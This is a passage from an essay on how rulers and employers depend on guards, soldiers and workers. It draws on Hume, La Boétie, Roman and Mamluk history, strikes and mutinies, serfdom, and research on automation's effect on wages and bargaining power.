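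Guards are a danger to an employer who has nobody stronger to protect him from them, such as a head of state or the man in the bunker in Rushkoff's story. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily. He argued that physical force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant people's beliefs that the government benefits them, that the ruler has a right to power, and that owners have a right to their property.

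Hume argued that a tyrant's power cannot rest on fear alone. One man can overpower only a few others by himself, so people fear a tyrant because others obey him, and those others need their own reason to obey. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he must have "led his mamalukes, or prætorian bands, like men, by their opinion."

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, the sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie wrote that he thought a tyrant's guards were mostly for show. The archers at the palace gate could turn away the poorly dressed and unarmed, he said, but not well-armed plotters, and more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than saved by them. In his account, four or five close associates kept the tyrant in place, each with followers who profited from the arrangement and had followers of their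 own. La Boétie concluded that people could bring this structure down simply by ceasing to serve.

Hume's two examples are harder for his theory than he acknowledged. In March 193 the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's household troops, killed the emperor Pertinax, who had reigned for less than three months and had tried to restore discipline. Cassius Dio, a historian and a senator in Rome at the time, described what followed as an auction, in which two men bid for the guards' support and Didius Julianus won by promising 25,000 sesterces a man. Opinion of right played little part in the guards' choice. But they could give Julianus control only of the palace. Septimius Severus, who commanded legions on the Danube, marched on Rome, and Julianus was dead after about nine weeks. Severus then dismissed the Praetorians and replaced them with his own soldiers. The case does support Hume's argument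 that hope of reward cannot create authority, since the reward is worth something only if others accept the person who promises it.

The Mamluks are the more troubling example, because their masters had set out to make them loyal. Egypt's sultans bought boys abroad, mostly Turks from the steppe, and trained them as cavalry. A boy without family or friends in the country had nobody but his master, so in Emerson's terms his dependence was about as high as anyone could make it. This seems to have kept the Mamluks loyal to the master who raised them. But when the sultan al-Salih Ayyub died in 1249, his son Turanshah inherited soldiers who had no attachment to him, and he began promoting his own men over them. They killed him in 1250. One of them soon became sultan, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of 1517.

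### What loyalty costs

A small calculation helps to compare the ways of keeping a guard loyal. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A guard stays loyal if

w + g ≥ pV − (1 − p)L.

A guard gains nothing by betraying the owner if w + g ≥ pV − (1 − p)L. Here w is the guard's pay and g is his goodwill, meaning what he would lose by betraying people he likes or a cause he believes in. V is what he could seize, p is his chance of success, and L is the penalty if he fails. If V = 1000, p = 0.2 and L = 100, the right-hand side is 200 − 80 = 120, so the owner has to pay a guard without goodwill at least 120.

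Each measure the investors discussed with Rushkoff changes one of these terms. Locks on the food lower V, collars raise L, and good treatment raises g. Any one of three changes would halve the necessary pay, to 60: locks that reduce V to 700, collars that raise L to 175, or goodwill worth 60.

Locks, collars and goodwill are not equally dependable. The locks are useless if the guards can force the owner to reveal the combination. Collars probably destroy goodwill, and an owner who gains 60 from fear but loses 60 from affection is no better off. The owner also needs someone to put the collars on the guards, and that person must be loyal too, which is Hume's point about fear. An heir may not inherit the guards' goodwill, as Turanshah found.

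Bowles and Jayadev argue that private employers tend to spend too much on monitoring workers and too little on paying them. An employer treats a dollar of extra pay and a dollar of monitoring as equal costs. For society as a whole, though, extra pay only moves money from one person to another, while monitoring uses up labour and equipment that could have produced something.

The danger depends mostly on p, the chance of success. With these numbers, each percentage point added to p raises the price of loyalty by 11. If p is below about 9 per cent, the owner need pay nothing extra for loyalty. The police and courts keep an ordinary security guard's chance of success roughly in this range.

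But p also depends on the other guards. Suppose ten of them protect a hoard of 10,000, so an equal share is 1000. A guard who tries to take that much alone might succeed one time in twenty, while all ten acting together would succeed four times in five. The price of his loyalty is zero if he would act alone, since 50 − 95 is negative, and 780 if the others would join him. He feels the same about the owner in both cases and differs only in what he expects his colleagues to do. Hume noticed this too, when he wrote that a ruler's power may rest on the presumed opinion of others. Guards who privately despise the owner may obey for years because each thinks the rest are loyal, and then all change sides within a day.

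The owner can't keep p low by having only a few poorly armed guards, because they would be no use against a mob. The political scientist Milan Svolik modelled this trade-off formally in *Contracting on Violence* (2013). In his model, a dictator who faces serious unrest needs the army to put it down, but the resources that let soldiers suppress the opposition also let them act against the dictator. They can then bargain for money, independence and a say in policy. An unpopular ruler therefore has to pay for a stronger army and also make concessions to keep it loyal, while a ruler with a contented population can manage with a weak one.

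### Robots and the one-man regime

Rulers with robot guards no longer depend on human ones. The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, repeated a forecast that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". The date was wrong, but her argument about the consequences of robot soldiers does not depend on when they arrive.

Arendt used "power" to mean people's ability to act together, and "violence" to mean the use of weapons and other instruments. In *On Violence*, the longer version of the essay, she wrote that no government had ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers, who are people acting together. She allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased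 (passage quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics*, 2013). Berkowitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, applied the remark to artificial intelligence and armed drones, which he expects to be most useful to regimes that rely on violence because they lack political support.

If Arendt was right, Hume's rule that government rests on opinion held only because rulers needed people to carry their weapons.

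The transition to robot guards could be dangerous for the owner. A guard stays loyal partly because of the pay he expects in future years. Suppose he values that pay at 120, just enough to keep him loyal, and the owner then orders robots that will arrive halfway through the rest of his career. His remaining pay is now worth 60, while the hoard is worth as much as before, so he has a reason to seize it before the robots arrive. An owner who wants the robots has to keep the order secret, pay the guards more in the meantime, or make them a credible promise about their future.

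The man with the push button may also need somebody to maintain the robots. If a single technician could turn the whole force against the owner, she would not have to share the hoard with nine others, so her V would be 10,000. With p still at 0.2 and L at 100, her loyalty costs 2000 − 80 = 1920, while ten human guards at 120 each cost 1200. On these numbers, the robots save the owner money on loyalty only if the technician's chance of success is below about 13 per cent, or if the robots don't need a technician.

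## When workers and soldiers withheld their service

Most people who won something from a ruler or an owner did it by stopping work or refusing to fight, though palace guards have sometimes seized power for themselves. If people gain bargaining power when the powerful depend on them, they should win concessions when they withhold their service. Many historical cases fit this pattern, but nearly all of them have a second explanation, and in some cases the powerful needed people badly and still conceded almost nothing.

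### Walking away from the work

The Romans told one of the oldest stories of this kind. The plebeians, citizens outside Rome's leading families, served in the infantry even though creditors could seize them for debt. In the historian Livy's account, the soldiers left the army in 494 BC, by the traditional date, and camped on a hill about three miles from the city. The leading families, or patricians, feared that an enemy would arrive before the soldiers came back, so they sent a negotiator. He told the soldiers a fable about limbs that refused to feed the belly and wasted away along with it. The fable works only if the belly has no other limbs to feed it. The plebeians came home after winning the right to their own officers, called tribunes, who could protect citizens against magistrates and whom no one could lawfully harm.

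The details of this story deserve little trust. Livy wrote more than four centuries after the events, complained that most early Roman records had perished when the Gauls burned the city around 390 BC, and knew a version in which the plebeians withdrew to a different hill. Even in his telling, the plebeians won an organisation but not an end to debt bondage, which they had complained about and which lasted for well over another century. By tradition they withdrew again more than once, and after the last withdrawal, in about 287 BC, the resolutions of their assembly bound all Romans.

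After the Black Death, English labourers withheld their work without an organisation, at least at first. The plague of 1348 and 1349 killed between a third and a half of the population, leaving landlords with far fewer people to work the same fields. Survivors asked for more pay and left if they did not get it. The king's council in 1349 and Parliament in 1351 ordered people without land or a trade of their own to accept work at pre-plague wages, and royal justices fined thousands who disobeyed. But landlords with corn to harvest gained by outbidding their neighbours, so employers broke the law too. High food prices cancelled much of the rise in pay for a generation, but by the middle of the fifteenth century a day's wage bought roughly twice as much as before the plague, and serfdom, the legal bond that tied villagers to a lord and his land, was dying out.

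Some of that gain had little to do with bargaining. With fewer people on the same land, each worker produced more, so both Y in the wage formula and the worker's fallback rose. When people bargained openly, in the revolt of 1381, they lost. Rebels marched on London and demanded an end to serfdom, and on 14 June Richard II granted them charters of freedom. He revoked the charters on 2 July, when most of the rebels had gone home and he had troops around him. Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is doubtful when the person making it will later have the power and motive to break it.

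Coal miners had a stronger position than either group, according to the political theorist Timothy Mitchell in *Carbon Democracy* (2011). By the late nineteenth century, factories, railways and cities ran on coal from a few districts, carried along a few railway lines. Small teams dug it underground, where managers could seldom watch them. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could together cut off a country's energy. Mitchell noted that American coal miners struck about three times as often between 1881 and 1905 as the average for major industries. He credited workers' power to cut off energy with much of the widening of the vote and the early welfare laws in Europe. Workers had fewer places to stop the flow of oil, because it needs few people above ground, flows through pipelines, and travels in tankers that can change course.

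Two British strikes show how much strikers' power depends on whether the employer can manage without them. In January 1972 miners stopped work and picketed power stations and fuel depots. Within weeks the government was imposing scheduled power cuts, and the miners won a rise well above their employer's offer. In March 1984 they struck against pit closures. By then ministers had built up large stocks of coal at the power stations, and most Nottinghamshire miners kept working behind police lines. The strikers returned a year later without an agreement. The miners did the same work in both disputes, but in the second, stored coal let the government do without the strikers for a year. A machine brought in against a strike would let an employer do without them permanently. The comparison isn't perfect, because a government that wants to close pits also needs their coal less.

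Mitchell's larger claim, that coal helped bring about democracy, is harder to defend. Germany also depended on coal, and Ruhr miners held mass strikes in 1889 and 1905. The miners won some changes to the mining law, but Germany's parliament did not gain control of the government until the end of the First World War.

### Rowers, conscripts and taxes

An Athenian who disliked democracy bluntly linked political rights to military service. The anonymous pamphleteer known as the Old Oligarch, who probably wrote in the 420s BC, admitted that it was fair for the poor of Athens to have more than the rich, because the poor rowed the ships that gave the city its power. One warship took 170 rowers, so a fleet of 200 took 34,000.

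The order of events only partly supports him. Cleisthenes laid the foundations of the democracy in 508 BC, about 25 years before Athens built its great fleet, but the reforms that stripped the aristocratic council of most of its powers came after the fleet, in the late 460s. Resident foreigners and slaves also rowed, but they did not get the vote. The clearest refusal came in 411 BC, when a group of oligarchs took over the city while the fleet lay at the island of Samos. The crews refused to recognise the new government, elected their own generals, and told each other that the city had revolted from them. The oligarchs fell after about four months, partly because of the crews' refusal, but also because they had quarrelled among themselves and lost the island of Euboea, on which Athens relied for supplies.

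In the twentieth century, governments needed infantry. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argued that mass warfare did a great deal to make governments tax the rich, and that scholars had given too much of the credit to elections and workers' parties. The legal scholar Daniel Hemel set out the main figures from their later book in *Taxation as Compensation*. In countries that mobilised for the First World War, the average top rate of income tax rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in 1920, while in comparable countries that did not mobilise, it rose from 10 per cent to 17. The gap between the two groups was smaller in the Second World War, partly because rates started higher and partly because countries that stayed out also raised theirs steeply.

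Universal male suffrage had no comparable effect. Scheve and Stasavage found no significant rise in top tax rates in the ten years after a country adopted it. In 1900, the countries that already had it taxed top incomes less, on average, than those that did not.

Scheve and Stasavage attribute the wartime rise in taxes on the rich to the argument that a state that conscripts young men should, in fairness, conscript wealth too. They coded speeches on tax fairness in the British Parliament and found that the share making this kind of compensatory argument rose from under 6 per cent before the war to 62 per cent during it. Hemel suspects that bargaining power mattered more than the speeches, because mass armies made manpower unusually valuable and the poor and middle class supplied most of it.

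Hemel's version also has a problem, because conscripts had no legal right to withhold their service. Whatever leverage they had must have been indirect. It may have come from the munitions workers who supplied them, from their votes after the war, or from the fear that they would mutiny, as French and Russian soldiers did in 1917. Neither version explains why high tax rates lasted so long. In the United States the top income tax rate stayed above 90 per cent for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70 per cent just as the government was sending more troops to Vietnam.

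War damage also limited the size of the concession. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited*, a study of twenty developed economies, finds that countries whose factories and buildings the war had badly damaged raised taxes on the rich much less, because politicians worried about paying for reconstruction. Their soldiers had presumably sacrificed as much as those of other countries. Scheve does not expect the old tax rates to return. He said in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* that future wars are more likely to involve drones and professional soldiers than mass armies.

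### Why rulers gave votes instead of money

Richard II's charters show the problem with a concession that the ruler can take back. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of democracy on the same problem. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they asked why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them, when paying the poor to stay quiet looks cheaper. They argued that the poor would not have believed the payments would continue.

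In their model, a rich elite governs and a poor majority can sometimes threaten a revolution. In an invented example, the poor have 10 a year each, taxes can transfer at most 6 more to each of them, and a revolution would leave them with 14 a year for good, after accounting for the destruction. They value each year's income at nine-tenths of the previous year's. In a year of unrest the elite offers the full 6, but everybody knows that the money will stop when the unrest ends.

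If unrest comes in one year out of five, the offer is worth as much to the poor as a steady income of 11.7. That is less than 14, so they would revolt. If they have the vote, they can set the tax themselves because they are the majority, and they get 16 every year. This costs the elite more than occasional payments but far less than a revolution, so the elite gives them the vote.

If unrest comes in four years out of five, the offer is worth 14.9, because the poor can nearly always demand it again. They accept the money, and the elite keeps its power. This outcome begins when the threat is present about 63 per cent of the time. A well-organised working class may therefore be less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this odd result to explain Germany, which had serious unrest and the largest socialist party in Europe. Its rulers introduced a welfare state but kept a voting system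 that left the landlords in charge.

Their British evidence is mostly about timing and motive. Riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Lord John Russell proposed further reform several times in the 1850s, but the Commons saw no need for it. After a sharp economic downturn and the Hyde Park riots of 1866, Parliament passed the Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and made workers the majority in every urban constituency.

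The Act of 1832 fits the theory less well than Grey's remark suggests. It raised the total electorate to only 813,000 and left the other 23 million people without a vote. In the basic model, a partial reform like this does not commit anyone to redistribution, because the poor still cannot outvote the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that a version with a middle class would allow for gradual steps. That may be right, but it would mean that Grey was placating the middle class and leaving the poor where they were, which is closer to a rival theory they discuss. The other two rival theories are that parties competing within the elite brought in new voters for their own advantage, and that the elite's values changed. They accept that all three played some part, and that the threat of revolution explains votes for poor men better than it explains votes for women.

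Scheve and Stasavage found that male suffrage did not raise top tax rates, which is a further problem for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Acemoglu and Robinson report that British taxes rose from 8.12 per cent of national product in 1867 to 18.8 per cent by 1927, but that period includes the First World War. They also cite a sharp fall in inequality between 1871 and 1901, but the economic historian Charles Feinstein had already disputed the underlying estimates in 1988. Their theory is more persuasive about why elites gave way than about how much the poor then received.

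The model also makes two assumptions that matter here. The first is that nobody can take the vote back. In France, a law of 1850 took it from 2.8 million men, only two years after universal male suffrage came in, and a coup followed in 1851. The second is that a revolution always succeeds if the poor attempt one. The model has no army, but in practice a crowd threatens a government mainly when the government cannot count on its soldiers.

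### Soldiers in front of crowds

In February 1917 (Julian calendar), women textile workers in Petrograd, the Russian capital, walked out over bread shortages. Within two days most of the city's factories had stopped. The tsar, Nicholas II, ordered the garrison to end the disorder, and on the 26th soldiers fired into the crowds and killed dozens. That night men of the Volynsky regiment, who had done some of the shooting, agreed not to fire on the crowds again. In the morning they killed their commanding officer and went to recruit other regiments, and by evening tens of thousands of soldiers had joined them. The tsar abdicated three days later.

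The workers had withheld labour and the soldiers had withheld force. The workers' action alone had not been enough to bring Nicholas down. Other factors also contributed to his fall. Many of the garrison were new recruits and reservists who dreaded the front. Nicholas had lost the support of his generals as well as his soldiers, and he finally gave way when the generals advised him to abdicate.

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had assembled several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and hospitals had stocked extra blood. Nobody fired. Some militiamen had stayed away, and the local party officials, who could not get a clear order from Berlin, pulled their forces back. The party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, nine days later. Within a month, border guards in Berlin, facing another crowd without clear orders,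 opened the Wall. In both cities the forces hesitated more than they mutinied. The East German leaders also knew that the Soviet Union, whose tanks had put down a rising in 1953, would keep its troops in barracks this time.

Four months earlier the Chinese government had faced much larger crowds in Beijing. It declared martial law on 20 May, but residents surrounded the first columns of troops and talked to them until they withdrew. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city. A military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. His army went in without him, along with units from other parts of the country, and on the night of 3 June the troops opened fire. They killed at least several hundred people, and perhaps several thousand.

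Xu's refusal was clearer than anything that happened in Leipzig, but it changed less because the government could replace him. The government had about three million soldiers and two weeks to find enough who would obey. In Petrograd, the refusal spread through the garrison in a day, before reliable troops could arrive. Beijing's senior leaders were also ready to use force and did not rely on a foreign protector, while East Germany's were unsure and had just lost theirs.

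### What the campaign data show

Three cases are too few to separate these causes. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, is the largest attempt to count such events. They listed 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. They called a campaign successful if it reached its stated goal within two years of its end and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that measure, 53 per cent of the major nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

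They also recorded whether the security forces defected, which they defined as a large-scale failure to carry out orders, not a few individual desertions. This happened in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of successful violent ones, so nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without it. Stephan and Chenoweth observe that in many of the 1989 revolutions, civilians and officials may have been the ones who shifted their loyalty.

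They reported that defections made nonviolent campaigns "forty-six times more likely to succeed". The figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The chance of success itself can't rise 46-fold, because these campaigns succeed about half the time anyway. If a campaign without defections had a 10% chance of success, multiplying its odds by 46 would raise that chance to about 84%. That is still an enormous effect, but the estimate comes from only 94 campaigns. They found no significant effect of defections among violent campaigns.

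Stephan and Chenoweth said that their study could not establish causes because it did not record the order of events. Soldiers may bring a government down by refusing orders, or they may refuse because they can see that it is about to fall. Contrary to their expectation, Stephan and Chenoweth found that defections were not significantly more likely when campaigns used peaceful methods.

Later work suggests that the measure was too coarse. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, separated the forms of disloyalty and found that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support. Desertion and changing sides were more likely in violent campaigns. The Leipzig militiamen did roughly what the study calls shirking. This is much easier for a soldier than mutiny, and it may be enough when the crowd is large and unarmed.

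Researchers now dispute whether peaceful campaigns do better than armed ones. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the eight main regressions from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. In three of them, the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant, although the printed table marked it as highly significant. A footnote explained that the marks referred to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together. Dworschak also reasoned that peaceful movements seldom make the news if a government crushes them early, and so added imaginary failed campaigns to the data. On average, adding one was enough to overturn the main finding.

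Crabtree and Holbein (2026) went further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*. They found that some results were misreported and concluded that the data give no clear basis for saying nonviolence has a substantial advantage, though they do not claim that it backfires. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) now has an erratum and corrected tables, both dated April 2026. In August, Chenoweth and Stephan responded with a working paper, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page as "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

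This dispute casts less doubt on the link between soldiers' refusal and a campaign's success. If governments crushed most of the missing campaigns early, the security forces facing them mostly obeyed orders. Including those campaigns would add cases in which soldiers obeyed and the campaign failed, so the link would look stronger.

The record has also become worse for protesters. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the list to 628 campaigns up to 2019. The overall success rates barely changed. Of the campaigns that had ended, 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones and 26 per cent of the violent ones had succeeded. But the success rate for nonviolent campaigns fell from a peak of 65 per cent in the 1990s to less than 34 per cent since 2010, when the rate for violent campaigns was 8 per cent. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard, reports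 that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010.

Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements. At their peak, campaigns in the 1990s involved an average of 2.7 per cent of the population, compared with only 1.3 per cent for those since 2010. Recent campaigns also rely too much on demonstrations and too little on general strikes and mass disobedience. This fits the idea of dependence, because people who march on Sunday and go to work on Monday express their views without withholding anything the government needs.

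### Needed and unfree

Scarce labour helped workers in England after the plague, but in eastern Europe, landlords who were short of labour eventually tied their peasants to the land. Russia's law code of 1649 completed the process there by removing the time limit on recovering runaway peasants. Over the previous two centuries, landlords in Poland and in Germany east of the Elbe had also increased their control over peasants, while serfdom was disappearing in the west.

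In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist together. If land is plentiful and peasants are free, any peasant can farm for himself, so nobody will work for a landlord for less than everything he produces. A landlord who wants an income therefore needs the state to stop peasants from leaving.

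The wage formula gives the same result. In the earlier example, a worker produced 100 a day, could get 40 elsewhere and earned 70, and the employer kept 30. Suppose the employer can now punish anyone who leaves, so severely that the worker's fallback falls from 40 to −80. The surplus is then 180, and the wage is −80 + 90 = 10. The employer needs the worker as much as before, since an empty position still yields nothing, but now keeps 90 instead of 30. The employer could therefore pay up to 60 a day per worker for guards and courts to make the threat real without losing money. Employers can gain more by coercing workers who are more valuable.

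Domar knew that his theory did not explain when coercion would succeed. After the Black Death, English landlords had the same motive for coercion as Russian ones, and Parliament passed laws to help them. In *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976), the historian Robert Brenner argued that scarcity alone could not explain why the outcomes differed, since population had fallen in both eastern and western Europe. He pointed to differences in how villages were organised. Villages in western Germany had long experience of running their common fields, choosing their own officers and fighting their lords over rents. Villages in the east were newer, and lords had often directed their settlement from the beginning, so they were less able to resist.

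Heide Wunder objected that eastern villages organised themselves more than Brenner allowed. Other historians have stressed the profits from selling grain to the west and the weakness of eastern towns, which gave runaways fewer places to go. The new serfdom also took hold a century or more after the plague, so it is an imperfect test of any theory about scarcity. But in none of these explanations does the landlords' need for labour help the peasants.

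American slavery is a harsher example. In 1860 nearly four million enslaved people lived in the United States, and the cotton they grew made up more than half of the country's exports by value. Landowners depended heavily on their labor, but enslaved people could not legally leave, marry, testify against a white person or, in most southern states, learn to read. They withheld effort, broke tools and ran away, and owners sometimes made concessions on the pace of work or allowed them a garden plot. But armed white patrols watched the roads, and federal law required officials in the free states to return those who escaped.

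The Civil War made it easier for enslaved people to withhold their labour. The planters had needed that labour just as much in 1860, but anyone who walked away then would probably have met a patrol. When Union troops came near during the war, enslaved people left the plantations in large numbers, about half a million of them by the end of the war, and nearly 180,000 Black men served in the Union army. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois called this a general strike in *Black Reconstruction* (1935). Union officers at first disagreed about whether to send the runaways back, but Congress forbade them to do so in March 1862.

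Workers therefore need to be free to leave and to have an employer who depends on them. This was nearly enough for the English labourer in 1350, because another landlord would offer him better terms. It is not enough when those in power can replace people one at a time, as the Chinese government replaced General Xu, or wait until they have gone home, as Richard II did. People then have to act together and stay organised afterwards, as the plebeians did through their tribunes.

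Both conditions depend on the enforcers. Until now, bringing back runaways, breaking up meetings and firing on marches has required people, who might choose not to do it. Domar's landlord had a strong reason to keep his peasants from leaving, but he needed other people's help to do it. If he could have done it alone, he would have had the same motive without needing to persuade anyone.

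## Replacing workers with machines, and the threat of doing so

Stored coal let the British government hold out against the miners for a year, but a machine can replace workers permanently. Even before an employer buys the machine, the possibility of buying it can lower workers' pay. High labour costs and frequent strikes give the employer a reason to buy it, so workers who are strong enough to win one strike may lead the employer to buy machines that help it defeat the next one.

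### Machines built to end strikes

In the 1820s, mule spinners were the hardest workers to replace in a Lancashire cotton mill. The mule drew out and twisted hundreds of threads at once on a moving carriage. An engine did part of the work, but a spinner had to push the carriage back while winding the thread at the right tension. Few men could do this, and when the spinners stopped work, most of the mill soon stopped too. During a strike around Hyde and Stalybridge in the mid-1820s, several mill owners asked the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts for a mule that needed no spinner. He patented one in 1825 and a much better one in 1830. Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired the factory owners, described this in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) and called the machine a creation "destined to restore order among the industrious classes".

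Karl Marx despised Ure's politics but accepted his account. In *Capital* (1867) he said that one could write a history of inventions made since 1830 purely for "supplying capital with weapons against the revolts of the working-class". He ranked the self-acting mule first among them.

Historians have found better evidence for the motive than for the result. In *Industrial Conflict as a Source of Technical Innovation* (1982), Tine Bruland also traced new machines in calico printing and wool combing to labour disputes. But the self-acting mule spread slowly, and mills that spun fine yarn kept the older kind for decades. The spinners did not disappear either. William Lazonick argued in *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979) that mill owners kept a man in charge of each pair of self-acting mules because the young assistants who mended broken threads needed supervision, and it suited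 the owners to leave that to him. By the end of the century these men had one of the strongest unions in Britain. The machine had taken over the most skilled part of their work, but the mills still relied on them to run the team.

The political theorist Langdon Winner made an American case famous in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, who ran his late father's reaper works in Chicago, added pneumatic moulding machines that hardly anyone had tried before to the foundry, at an estimated cost of $500,000. He wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled moulders who had organised the union at the works. The machines let unskilled men make iron castings, but the castings were worse than the old ones and cost more. The company gave the machines up after three years, by which time the union was gone.

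Winner took this story from one labour historian, Robert Ozanne. McCormick's remark is good evidence of his motive. The poor castings are weaker evidence than they look, because an employer who simply misjudged an untried machine would also have given it up. Winner's other well-known example, the low bridges that Robert Moses supposedly built to keep buses away from Long Island's beaches, has not held up well. The sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that buses were already banned from the parkways under those bridges.

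McCormick still needed guards after bringing in the machines, even if Winner was right about the foundry. In May 1886 police at the works fired on a crowd of strikers, and a protest the next day in Haymarket Square ended with a bomb and more shooting.

### Why strong workers attract machines

An employer who has built a factory can't get the money back by closing it. Workers who can stop production can therefore demand part of the income the employer was counting on to cover the cost of building. Economists call this holdup, and an employer who expects it may prefer machines even when people would be cheaper.

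Suppose each job in a new plant yields 100 a day, the plant costs 30 a day per job to finance, and a worker could earn 40 elsewhere. Once the plant is built, the employer owes the 30 regardless, so the two sides bargain over the 60 between 40 and 100. If they split it equally, the wage is 70 and the employer keeps 30, which just covers the plant. Now suppose the employer could design the plant around a robot that costs 65 a day. That would leave 35, or a profit of 5 after financing the plant, so the employer chooses the robot, although a person would have taken the job for anything above 40.

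Both sides would have done better if the employer had hired people at a wage of 60, which would have given it a profit of 10. But the employer has no reason to believe a promise from the workers not to ask for more once the plant is open, and because of this commitment problem the workers lose their jobs.

In *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation*, Presidente (2023) looked for this pattern in a sample of advanced and developing economies. Countries whose institutions favoured labour invested more in industrial robots, and institutions explained a substantial share of the differences between countries. The link was stronger in industries with high sunk costs (money a firm cannot recover), as the holdup theory predicts.

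Countries with strong unions also tend to differ from others in many ways, such as being richer and having older workforces. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Demographics and Automation* (2022), attributed about 35 per cent of the variation in countries' robot investment to ageing alone. The comparison between industries reduces this problem, since a country's age structure is the same for all its industries, but does not remove it, because carmaking and other heavy industries have high sunk costs and are also where robots have been most useful.

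In an earlier version of the paper, Presidente (2020) concluded that policies to strengthen workers' bargaining power might reduce their chances of employment. The abstract of the published version omits this conclusion, which may be right. Even if unions drive firms to buy robots, workers would not necessarily be better off without unions, because they might have kept their jobs only at pay close to their fallback.

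In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo found a related pattern in the United States. Some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere. A firm saves most by automating those jobs first, so automation destroys the extra pay as well as the work. Using data from 1980 to 2016, they estimated that automation accounted for 52 per cent of the growth in wage inequality between groups of workers, and that lost extra pay made up about a fifth of this effect. They also calculated that losing this extra pay offset between 60 and 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation. This is because, as in the example of the plant, a firm that replaces a worker who earns 70 but would have accepted 41 saves 70, while the economy saves much less.

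### Lower pay before any machine arrives

The threat of automation is harder to study than automation itself, because when the threat works, employers don't buy robots that researchers could count. In the wage example at the beginning, the threat of buying a machine could reduce a worker's pay from 70 to 45 even if nobody bought it. Researchers have investigated in two ways whether this happens in practice.

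*Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024) presents the finished version of Leduc and Liu's model. In the model, the threat to automate is strongest in a boom, when vacancies are hard to fill and workers could otherwise ask for much more. The threat holds wages back, and firms adjust by hiring and firing, so unemployment swings more than wages do. US data show the same pattern, with large swings in unemployment and vacancies but small ones in real wages, which standard models struggle to reproduce. In a summary for general readers, *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), Leduc and Liu also attributed to automation a substantial part of the fall in labour's share of US national income over the previous twenty years.

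This test shows only that the threat of replacing workers with machines could explain the data. Long contracts or a reluctance to cut pay would also keep wages steady.

A more direct study is Arnoud (2019), *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, which combines a large US household survey with an index of how easily machines could do the work of each occupation. Arnoud found that the threat of automation lowered wages even where firms had not adopted the machines. Experience also added less to pay in the threatened occupations. An employer has less to fear from losing an experienced worker if a machine can do the same job.

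Arnoud found a larger effect in labour markets with stronger unions. The arithmetic of bargaining predicts this, even though unions exist to resist such pressure, because workers with more bargaining power receive more of the surplus and so have more to lose. In the earlier example, a robot that cost 50 took 25 off the wage of a worker who received half of the surplus. It would take 40 off the wage of a worker who received four-fifths.

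The main doubt about the study is whether the index measures only automation. Jobs that a machine could do are often ones that a firm could also move abroad or divide into simpler tasks. Any of these options gives the employer more bargaining power, and the index cannot easily separate them. The result is still good evidence that workers are paid less when their employer has some alternative to them, though it is less certain that the alternative is a robot.

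### Jobs, wages and union members

Once firms install robots, the effect on jobs varies widely from place to place. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent.

Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner found no such loss of total employment in Germany. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), they estimated that each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs offset these losses. The losses fell mostly on young people who would otherwise have entered manufacturing. Workers already in the factories usually stayed with their employers, often in different jobs.

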